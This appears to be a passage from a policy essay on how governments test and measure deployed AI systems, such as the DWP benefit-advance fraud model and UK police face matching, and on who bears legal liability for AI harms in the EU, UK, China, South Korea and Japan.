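But there are good reasons to keep testing and regulation apart. Developers give the institute early versions of their models to test for weaknesses, and they would probably be more guarded if every weakness could lead to a fine. Researchers also need to be able to publish uncertain results. A regulator that expects to defend its decisions in court has reason to wait for stronger evidence, or to choose tests that are easy to defend over tests that find new problems. And an institute that had approved a model would be embarrassed to report a year later that the model was dangerous. Britain separates these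 roles in aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another regulates airlines.

The committee wants the government to decide how much risk is acceptable, informed by research and accountable to Parliament. This fits reasonably well with having a separate institute do the testing, because tests can estimate how much a model helps an amateur write a laboratory procedure but can't determine how much help is acceptable.

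The institute could stay separate from the regulator even if access to models became compulsory. Parliament could let a regulator order a developer to provide a model, ask the institute to test it, and decide what to do about the results. Developers might cooperate less willingly, but they could no longer withdraw at the request of another government. If the regulator could also order deployers to hand over their records, the institute could check whether the models that did well in its tests also did well for a bank's customers.

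## What have governments measured about the effects of AI already in use?

AI safety institutes can't see deployers' records, but a government that deploys AI has its own. Some welfare departments and police forces have used these records, or brought in outside testers, to find out how often a system is wrong and which people it is wrong about.

### Benefit advances in Britain

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. The model refers high-risk requests to an employee and can't refuse any itself. The employee decides whether to pay without knowing that the referral came from the model.

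DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) analyses requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group of claimants, DWP calculated how often the model referred them and how often staff then rejected the request, which DWP counts as a correct referral. It divided each rate by the same rate for a comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
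|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

If one group's requests are more often fraudulent, a good model should refer that group more often and be right at least as often when it does. The results fit this pattern for people under 35 but not for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred the older group 2.8 times as often, but those referrals were right only 58% as often. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it had expected.

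The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but staff rejected about the same share of the referred requests from both groups. DWP counted this as another inconsistency that retraining should reduce. Even when rejection rates are equal, honest people in one group can be more likely to be checked than those in the other. If 10,000 people from each group asked for an advance, the model might refer 100 UK nationals and 227 non-UK nationals. If staff then rejected 20% of the referred requests from each group, they would have checked 80 UK nationals and 182 non-UK nationals whose requests they went on to accept.

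A wrong referral caused most people little delay. Half of those whom the model flagged and staff then approved waited a day or less for their money, while most unflagged applicants got it the same day. The median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, though, and a long wait matters because people ask for an advance when they are short of money.

### Missing data on race, sex and disability

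Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could analyse. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about the others, and DWP doesn't use the answers unless at least 70% of a group responds. The people whom the model flagged fell short of that. The model could therefore refer Black claimants at twice the rate of white claimants without DWP knowing. Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

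DWP was right not to publish ratios based on the few people who answered, since those people may differ from everyone else. But its assessment finds "minimal concerns of discrimination", which is too confident without figures on race, sex or disability.

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. DUO didn't record students' ethnic background, so auditors used data on migration background from Statistics Netherlands, which gave them totals for each risk group without identifying anyone. The totals showed that the profile had selected students with a non-European background more often than others. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to compensate students. Britain could probably make a similar comparison by linking benefit records to the census.

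### How many honest people does the model flag?

DWP's assessment doesn't give the number of requests that the model flagged, but other published figures allow a rough estimate.

DWP puts fraud and error in advances at between £0 and £60 million a year, out of about £800 million paid. At most, then, about 7.5% of advances are fraudulent or wrong. It also says that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as a random sample does. The sample mixes high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which must mean the same fraction of each. If half the sample were high-risk requests, the model could not be more than twice as good as the sample. So if 7.5% of all requests are fraudulent, the share among flagged requests is:

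2.9 × 7.5% ≈ 22%

Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told Parliament that over three years staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). If those were 22% of the flagged requests, the model flagged about 10,700 a year, and staff then cleared the people who made about 8,400 of them.

The number of honest people is higher if fraud is rarer. The last column below is based on the assumption that the model scores a million people a year, roughly the figure in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

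| Fraudulent share of all requests | Fraudulent share of flagged requests | Flagged each year | Flagged, then cleared | Share of honest applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 22% | 10,700 | 8,400 | 0.9% |
| 3% | 8.7% | 26,800 | 24,500 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 80,400 | 78,100 | 7.9% |

In the top row, the model flags only 0.9% of honest applicants, yet nearly four in five of the people it flags are honest, because honest applicants are so numerous that even this small share outnumbers the fraudsters it catches. The estimate assumes that fraud makes up the same share of applications by number as by value and that staff recognise fraud when they see it. The true figures could therefore be quite different, an uncertainty DWP could resolve by publishing a single figure.

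Facial recognition can scan large crowds without producing mostly false alerts if its error rate is low enough. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In 2024–25 the system raised 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, and the alerts led to 962 arrests, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The false-positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces. At a rate of 0.1%, the system would have raised about 3,300 false alerts, more than the number of correct ones.

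### Did the model reduce fraud?

DWP says that the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of fraud in advances, but the evidence is thin. The estimate was £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen between those years. It was probably higher before that, since the National Audit Office had estimated about 100,000 fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. However, DWP also brought in other controls after 2020, which could explain part of any fall. According to Schofield, the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years. DWP didn't answer when Trendall asked whether that exceeded the model's cost.

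There was no comparison group, so nobody can separate the model's effect from that of the other controls. DWP could create one by switching the model off for a random tenth of requests and later investigating a sample from both groups. This might let through a little more fraud for a while, but the experiment would cost little because the savings are under £2 million a year.

Schofield also told Parliament that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. DWP does run such checks on benefits as a whole. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that DWP investigates random samples covering 91% of its benefit spending, which is how it knows that fraud accounted for 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26.

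Random checks also prevent a feedback loop. For example, if 5% of claims are fraudulent in each of two towns, but a model selects 1,000 claimants for inspection in one and 100 in the other, inspectors will find about 50 fraudsters in the first town and 5 in the second. A new model trained on those results, without allowing for the number of inspections, would predict ten times as much fraud in the first town and direct even more inspectors there. DWP guards against this by mixing some low-risk requests into the cases that staff review.

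In November 2026 DWP was testing another model, this time to choose which Universal Credit claims to review (IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026)). It should be easier to evaluate, because the annual random samples already show the amount of fraud that inspectors find without a model.

### Police face matching

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs for a face that matches a suspect's, for example from a doorbell camera. They run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office, the interior ministry, had the UK's measurement institute test the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes what it did:

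1. It took pictures of 401 volunteers, including custody-style photographs, phone pictures and selfies, that a research team had collected in 2022.
2. It built a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.
3. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database, to see whether the software found them.
4. It ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database. Any match in these searches was false.

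The software scores how alike two faces are, and police can set a threshold below which it returns nothing.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right person | 99.8% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| False match, all volunteers | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% |
| False match, white men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| False match, white women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| False match, Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0% |
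| False match, Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| False match, Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| False match, Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned a false match about 100 times as often as a search for a white woman who wasn't in it. At 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but the software found 87% of the Black volunteers it should have found, compared with 91% of white and 98% of Asian volunteers.

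A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory estimated which groups these people would come from if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches, although they account for 1% of arrests among the six groups.

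These figures don't apply directly to police work. The real database is about a hundred times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike, and it doesn't contain equal numbers of each group. The test pictures were also mostly better than a typical frame from a security camera. The laboratory tested only the software, whereas in police work a trained operator and an investigating officer review each match before acting on it, though nobody has published how many false matches they catch.

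### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

UK police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased. Police documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the chiefs raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

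Whether that fall was a loss or a benefit depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false match and only about 7% of the correct ones, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But blurry pictures also lower the scores of correct matches, so the police probably lost some useful leads too. They could have estimated how many by checking what happened to a few hundred of the leads that the higher threshold would have removed.

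The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, it did that only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the false matches occur, which suggests that the police's threshold was in that range.

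By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but the number of people questioned because of a false match was unknown. In December the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm, which can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Police also reissued their guidance. The laboratory had measured error rates rather than outcomes, but the government also asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, in an inspection due to begin by March 2026 (Parallel Parliament's *Police*).

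The police may have been able to avoid using the biased software. It dates from 2020, and its maker has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The police were still using the old version when the laboratory tested it.

### Comparing AI with people

Even an accurate measurement of a system's mistakes doesn't show whether people would have made fewer. Amsterdam tried to find this out before relying on a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city found that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often, and adjusted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed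 investigation, and the city dropped it.

Amsterdam's result suggests that removing bias once, during development, may not be enough. The model passed its fairness checks on old data but failed on new applicants, and the city discovered this only through the pilot.

Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about ¥1 billion (around $7 million) on a system to help officials decide whether to take a child into protective custody. It tested the system on 100 past cases, and experienced officials judged about 60 of the results wrong. In response, the agency postponed the launch in 2025. The test evaluated the system's capability on real cases before it was in use.

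Sweden has produced much stronger evidence, in health care. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in the public breast-screening programme to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The AI selected which scans needed two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial shows fairly convincingly that AI support did not cause the programme to miss more cancers. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

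The Swedish researchers could randomise because radiologists had long worked in a standard way and the programme could follow every woman for two years. A welfare department could also choose claims at random, but it would have to investigate claims the model had not flagged to learn what it missed. Police would find it even harder to learn what a system missed, because they often never find out who a suspect was.

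### Counting users instead

Official statistics mostly count how many organisations use AI. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used it in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. These counts are useful for judging how quickly AI is spreading, but they don't distinguish a bakery that drafts advertisements with a chatbot from a bank that uses AI to refuse loans.

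Britain's figures on public bodies also do not measure how often AI systems make mistakes. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, puts the number of public-sector AI contracts at more than 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion. Trendall counted 125 published transparency records in April 2026, all but nine of them released since the start of 2025. POST reports that police ran 252,798 retrospective face searches in 2024.

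Statistics offices already survey companies about what they use AI for. With little extra work, they could also ask whether a company has compared results between groups of customers or applicants, and whether it changed anything afterwards. Companies might overstate what they do, but a low figure would still show that few make these comparisons.

### Who made the measurements happen?

Ministers refused to publish DWP's results, saying fraudsters could use them (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*). This argument has some merit, because the table DWP eventually released shows that the model is much less likely to refer people who report an illness, and a fraudster could invent one. The case for hiding results by age or nationality is weaker.

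In an annual report, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said only that its fairness results raised no "immediate concerns", which Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticises. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then used freedom of information law to obtain a February 2024 analysis of DWP's AI fraud detection system, which showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). After criticism from the Public Accounts Committee, DWP promised to publish its analysis (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). The model's transparency record eventually appeared with details blacked out in 17 fields.

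| System | Who measured it | What led to the measurement | How the results came out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit advances, UK | DWP | Equality duty and pressure from Parliament | Freedom of information request, then publication | DWP decided to retrain the model |
| Police face matching, UK | National Physical Laboratory | Home Office commission | Publication, with journalists revealing the reversed threshold | New algorithm and an inspection |
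| Student grants, Netherlands | Outside auditors | Journalists' investigation | Government publication | Apology and compensation |
| Welfare applications, Amsterdam | The city | Voluntary pilot | The city, then journalists | The city dropped the model |
| Child protection, Japan | Children and Families Agency | Trial before launch | Press reports | The agency postponed the launch |

Legal duties made some of these measurements more likely, and both DWP and the Home Office cite the public sector equality duty. But that duty doesn't clearly require them to publish their findings or tell regulators. The ICO learned of the face-matching bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police did, even though it met regularly with the police and the Home Office (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)).

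Voluntary studies can be excellent, as in Amsterdam, but the agency decides whether to do one and often whether to make it public. Journalists and campaigners are good at forcing agencies to release existing results. They can rarely produce results themselves, because they don't have the records and need a reason to suspect a particular system.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes regular audits of public-sector AI while it is in use. These audits would help most if the law also set a deadline for publishing the results. The police had their findings for over a year, during which they could have run about 300,000 searches.

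None of these systems belonged to a private employer. Freedom of information laws don't cover a company whose CV-screening tool rejects too many women, and a parliamentary committee is unlikely to ask for the tool's selection ratio.

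## Who pays for the harm, and what must the victim prove?

A rejected applicant normally has to sue to get compensation, and if she does, a court can order a private employer to hand over its shortlists. A regulator may fine a deployer that fails to keep logs or a vendor that fails to monitor its tool, but the money goes to the state. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the AI Act gives individuals little recourse beyond a right to an explanation and a right to complain to the authorities.

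To win damages, a victim generally has to prove that she suffered a harm the law recognises, that somebody is legally responsible for what went wrong, and that what went wrong caused the harm. If a company neglected a duty to monitor, that can help her show it was careless. To show that the carelessness caused her loss, she would also have to prove that proper monitoring would have revealed the fault in time for someone to fix it.

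### Software becomes a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every care, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An organisation that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a hospital that built its own triage tool could be liable without fault.

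A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise later from updates or machine learning under their control. They can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

| Harms the directive covers | Harms it leaves out |
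|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination and breaches of privacy |
| Damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work | Purely financial loss, such as the cost of a refused loan |
| Loss or corruption of data that nobody uses for work | Damage to the defective product itself |

Victims may still claim for the harms on the right under other laws.

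Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while five countries had made no visible progress. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026)). A victim normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has implemented it in law, though she may be able to sue the state for the delay.

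The new directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software and has no comparable rules on evidence. But if an update or continued learning substantially modifies an AI system, the new directive treats it as a new product from that moment.

### The directive that never passed

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims bring claims based on fault, including for discrimination in hiring. It would have let courts order providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, even before the victim sued. If the victim then proved fault, the court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output.

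In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). Axel Voss, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). The Commission had revised the text only seven months earlier to give deployers more responsibility (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*).

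One of the proposal's recitals suggested that it would not cover harm from a human decision when AI had only given advice. This was a serious weakness, because most triage and hiring tools only give advice. Verfassungsblog argues that courts could have read the recital narrowly where the advice had largely shaped the decision. Even so, the proposal's withdrawal means that rejected applicants will not get the help with evidence that injured patients will get.

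### How British contracts move the cost

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a legal statement on AI. It concluded that English private law can generally deal with harm from AI without wholesale reform, according to Freshfields (2026). Where the parties have a contract, the contract will usually determine who pays. Otherwise a victim will mostly rely on negligence, which means proving that somebody owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her loss. Stevens & Bolton note that the statement isn't binding and leaves out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities.

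Purely financial losses are harder to recover, because English law normally requires a "special relationship" in which one party has accepted responsibility towards the other. A customer misled by a bank's mortgage chatbot has such a relationship with the bank, but probably not with the company that made the underlying model.

Warranties, indemnities and liability caps typically determine how much of a loss a deployer can pass back to its supplier, according to Pinsent Masons. Suppose a hospital pays an injured patient £400,000 and the vendor of its triage tool was three-quarters to blame. If no contract term covers this, the hospital could recover £300,000 from the vendor. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of £50,000, the hospital bears £350,000. The cap doesn't reduce what the patient receives, and a court may strike it down if it is unreasonable and in the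 vendor's standard terms.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects to this freedom. The barrister Louise Hooper told the committee in December 2025 that the law leaves businesses to work out between themselves what is reasonable. The committee wants everyone in the supply chain to have a duty of due diligence, with its extent depending on their role and how serious the risk is. Such a duty would make developers check their systems, but unless the law also restricted caps on liability, a hospital could still pay for most of a developer's mistake.

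The EU's directive prevents manufacturers from using contracts to limit what they owe the victim. It still lets companies divide the cost among themselves.

### Agents, products and services in Asia

South Korea hasn't decided how to divide responsibility when an AI agent causes harm by itself. Jung Jun-hwa, a parliamentary researcher, pointed out this gap at the November seminar, using the example of a model that worked properly when its developer supplied it but became faulty after further training or updates (Kim Dong-won). Jung wants the government to consider how existing compensation law and insurance should apply. Korea's Product Liability Act covers movable goods, so it applies more clearly to software inside a medical device than to software a hospital uses online.

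Japan's product liability law also excludes stand-alone software, so people harmed by it must usually prove negligence or rely on a contract. The economy ministry's guidance on civil liability for AI explains how these rules apply but doesn't bind the courts.

Chinese courts have decided some of the first cases on generative AI. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its image generator had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television hero. The company was using another firm's model. The court held that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and so was at fault, because it had neglected regulatory duties to provide a complaints channel, warn users about infringement and label its images.

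The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim over a chatbot that had given a user false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that a chatbot can't make promises on its company's behalf. It treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault, and it found that the company had taken reasonable precautions. The user also hadn't shown that the mistake caused him any loss. He would probably have lost under the EU's directive too, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss.

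### A missed heart attack

Imagine that a woman arrives at a hospital with nausea and pain in her jaw. A triage tool that the hospital bought in 2027 rates her as low priority. The nurse accepts the rating, and the woman waits four hours while having a heart attack that permanently damages her heart.

In the EU, she could sue the toolmaker under the new directive:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and the rating.
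2. The court orders the toolmaker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and logs. It can require the company to present them in an understandable form, and it must protect trade secrets.
3. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective. It does the same if she shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for example by lacking logs that the law requires.
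4. If the case is still too complex for her to prove, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

One missed heart attack doesn't prove a defect, because no triage method catches them all. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tool catches 97% of heart attacks in men and 85% in women, while nurses working alone catch 95% in both. A woman whose heart attack it missed would have a strong argument that women could expect better, but only if somebody had measured the tool's results separately for each sex. The hospital holds the records for that comparison. If she sues only the toolmaker, the directive doesn't entitle her to the hospital's evidence, though national law may.

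She could also sue the hospital, but in most member states she would have to prove that its care was negligent. Her lawyers would ask whether the nurse should have noticed the symptoms and whether the hospital had ignored earlier misses.

Even after proving a defect or negligence, a patient whose treatment was delayed must show that faster treatment would have helped. If faster treatment would have prevented the damage in 40% of similar patients, an English court would normally award nothing, because the delay probably made no difference. At 60%, the court would award full compensation. French courts can instead compensate a patient for a lost chance, so a patient who lost a 40% chance of avoiding €200,000 of harm could receive €80,000.

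British patients can sue the hospital for negligence. They can also sue the toolmaker, but it is unclear whether Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable without fault, covers stand-alone software. Northern Ireland must implement the EU's new directive (CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*), so patients there could have a better claim against the toolmaker than patients in Great Britain.

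China's Civil Code lets a patient harmed by a defective medical device claim compensation from either the manufacturer or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from the manufacturer. A patient who claims that the hospital gave poor care must prove fault, but the court presumes fault if the hospital hides or destroys her records. In South Korea, a patient must prove the hospital's negligence, but since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, courts can presume that the negligence caused the harm once she shows that it probably did.

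### A rejected applicant

The woman the CV tool rejected can't use the Product Liability Directive, because it doesn't cover discrimination. In the EU she would sue the employer under equal treatment law, but she would first need facts that suggest discrimination. In a 2012 case brought by the software developer Galina Meister, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else or why. But a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information.

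Data protection law entitles her to her own data, but not to the selection ratio.

It is also hard for a rejected woman to prove her own loss. The tool rejected 860 women. At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted 60 more, so a woman picked at random from the 860 has only a 7% chance of being one of them. Compensation may therefore be small. In Germany, for instance, an applicant who wouldn't have got the job anyway can receive at most three months' pay.

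In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that people who claim a test disadvantages their group don't have to explain why it does. The case concerned a civil service test that ethnic minority candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could explain. An applicant rejected by an AI hiring tool therefore doesn't need to understand how the tool works, though the employer can still try to show that she failed for an unrelated reason. If the employer didn't intend to discriminate, the tribunal must consider other remedies before it awards compensation.

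South Korea's equal employment law gives job applicants more protection on paper. It covers indirect discrimination against them and puts the burden of proof on the employer. The Labour Relations Commission can order compensation without a full court case. In China, an applicant can sue for a breach of her right to equal employment, but the law doesn't clearly define indirect discrimination, so a statistical gap may not be enough to prove her case. She could also use data protection law, under which an organisation that harms someone by mishandling personal data must prove it wasn't at fault.

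| | Who can be sued | What the victim must prove | Whether logs and impact assessments reach her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, EU | Toolmaker and hospital | Toolmaker: a defect that caused injury, with help from presumptions. Hospital: usually negligence | Her own records on request. The court can order the toolmaker to disclose more, and national law governs the hospital's evidence |
| Heart attack, UK | Hospital and toolmaker | Negligence that caused injury, or a defect if the software counts as a product | Her own records on request, the rest by court order |
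| Heart attack, China | Hospital and toolmaker | Hospital: fault, or a defect in a medical device. Toolmaker: a defect | Her own medical records on request, the rest only if the court orders it |
| Heart attack, South Korea | Hospital and toolmaker | Hospital: negligence and a probable link to the injury. Toolmaker: negligence, or a defect if the software counts as a product | Her own medical records on request, the rest only if the court orders it |
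| CV tool, EU | Employer, rarely the vendor | Facts that suggest discrimination, which the employer must then answer | Her own data on request. Wider records depend on national court rules |
| CV tool, UK | Employer, and the vendor if it knowingly helped | A disadvantage to women that she shared, which the employer must then justify | Her own data on request, the rest by tribunal order |
| CV tool, China | Employer, rarely the vendor | Discrimination, or harm from the misuse of her data | Her own data on request. The employer must keep its data protection assessment but needn't show it to her |
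| CV tool, South Korea | Employer, rarely the vendor | Unequal treatment or results, with the burden of proof on the employer | Her own data on request. The vendor's records go to the ministry, not to her |

None of the four gives either woman an automatic right to see an impact assessment.

### Who should pay?

The economic case for making developers pay is that they can often prevent harm most cheaply. Suppose 40 hospitals use the triage tool and a hidden flaw causes €500,000 of harm a year. The vendor could fix it for €100,000, while each hospital could protect its own patients with checks costing €20,000 a year. If the hospitals are liable, each expects to pay €12,500 a year and has no financial reason to spend €20,000 on checks. If the vendor is liable, it saves money by fixing the flaw. The hospitals could split the cost of the fix, at €2,500 each, but they would first have to know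 about the flaw.

The answer changes if one hospital switches off the tool's warnings at night because they annoy the staff. The vendor can't easily prevent this, and making it pay for the resulting harm would raise the tool's price for the 39 careful hospitals.

There is also a good argument for letting victims claim from the deployer, who benefits from the system and is known to the victim. A job applicant knows which company rejected her, but may never learn whose software ranked her CV or whose model that software used. Still, strict liability for every deployer would be harsh on a small clinic that could not have found the flaw. Mozilla (2025) proposes that companies along the supply chain share liability where they are at fault, and that victims get easier access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof.

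The European Parliament debated AI liability again on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules, while the centre-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Her argument is stronger on preventing harm than on compensating victims, because the Act provides no compensation. A stronger argument would be to wait and see how the Product Liability Directive works, although that will reveal little about discrimination.

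The directive will also do little about harm from AI that companies are still testing. It compensates people but not businesses, and a developer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large developers' experiments go wrong.

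A sensible compromise would be to let the victim claim from the deployer, and let the deployer recover the developer's share regardless of the contract between them. China's rule on defective medical devices already lets patients claim from the hospital. The victim would also need a direct claim against the developer in case the deployer went bankrupt.

Changing who pays won't help a victim who has no evidence, though, and employers would still have an incentive not to measure their results. The Product Liability Directive addresses a similar problem by letting courts presume a defect when a product lacks the logs that the law requires. Legislators could extend this idea to hiring by requiring large employers to record selection rates when they use AI tools, and by having courts presume discrimination if the figures are missing.
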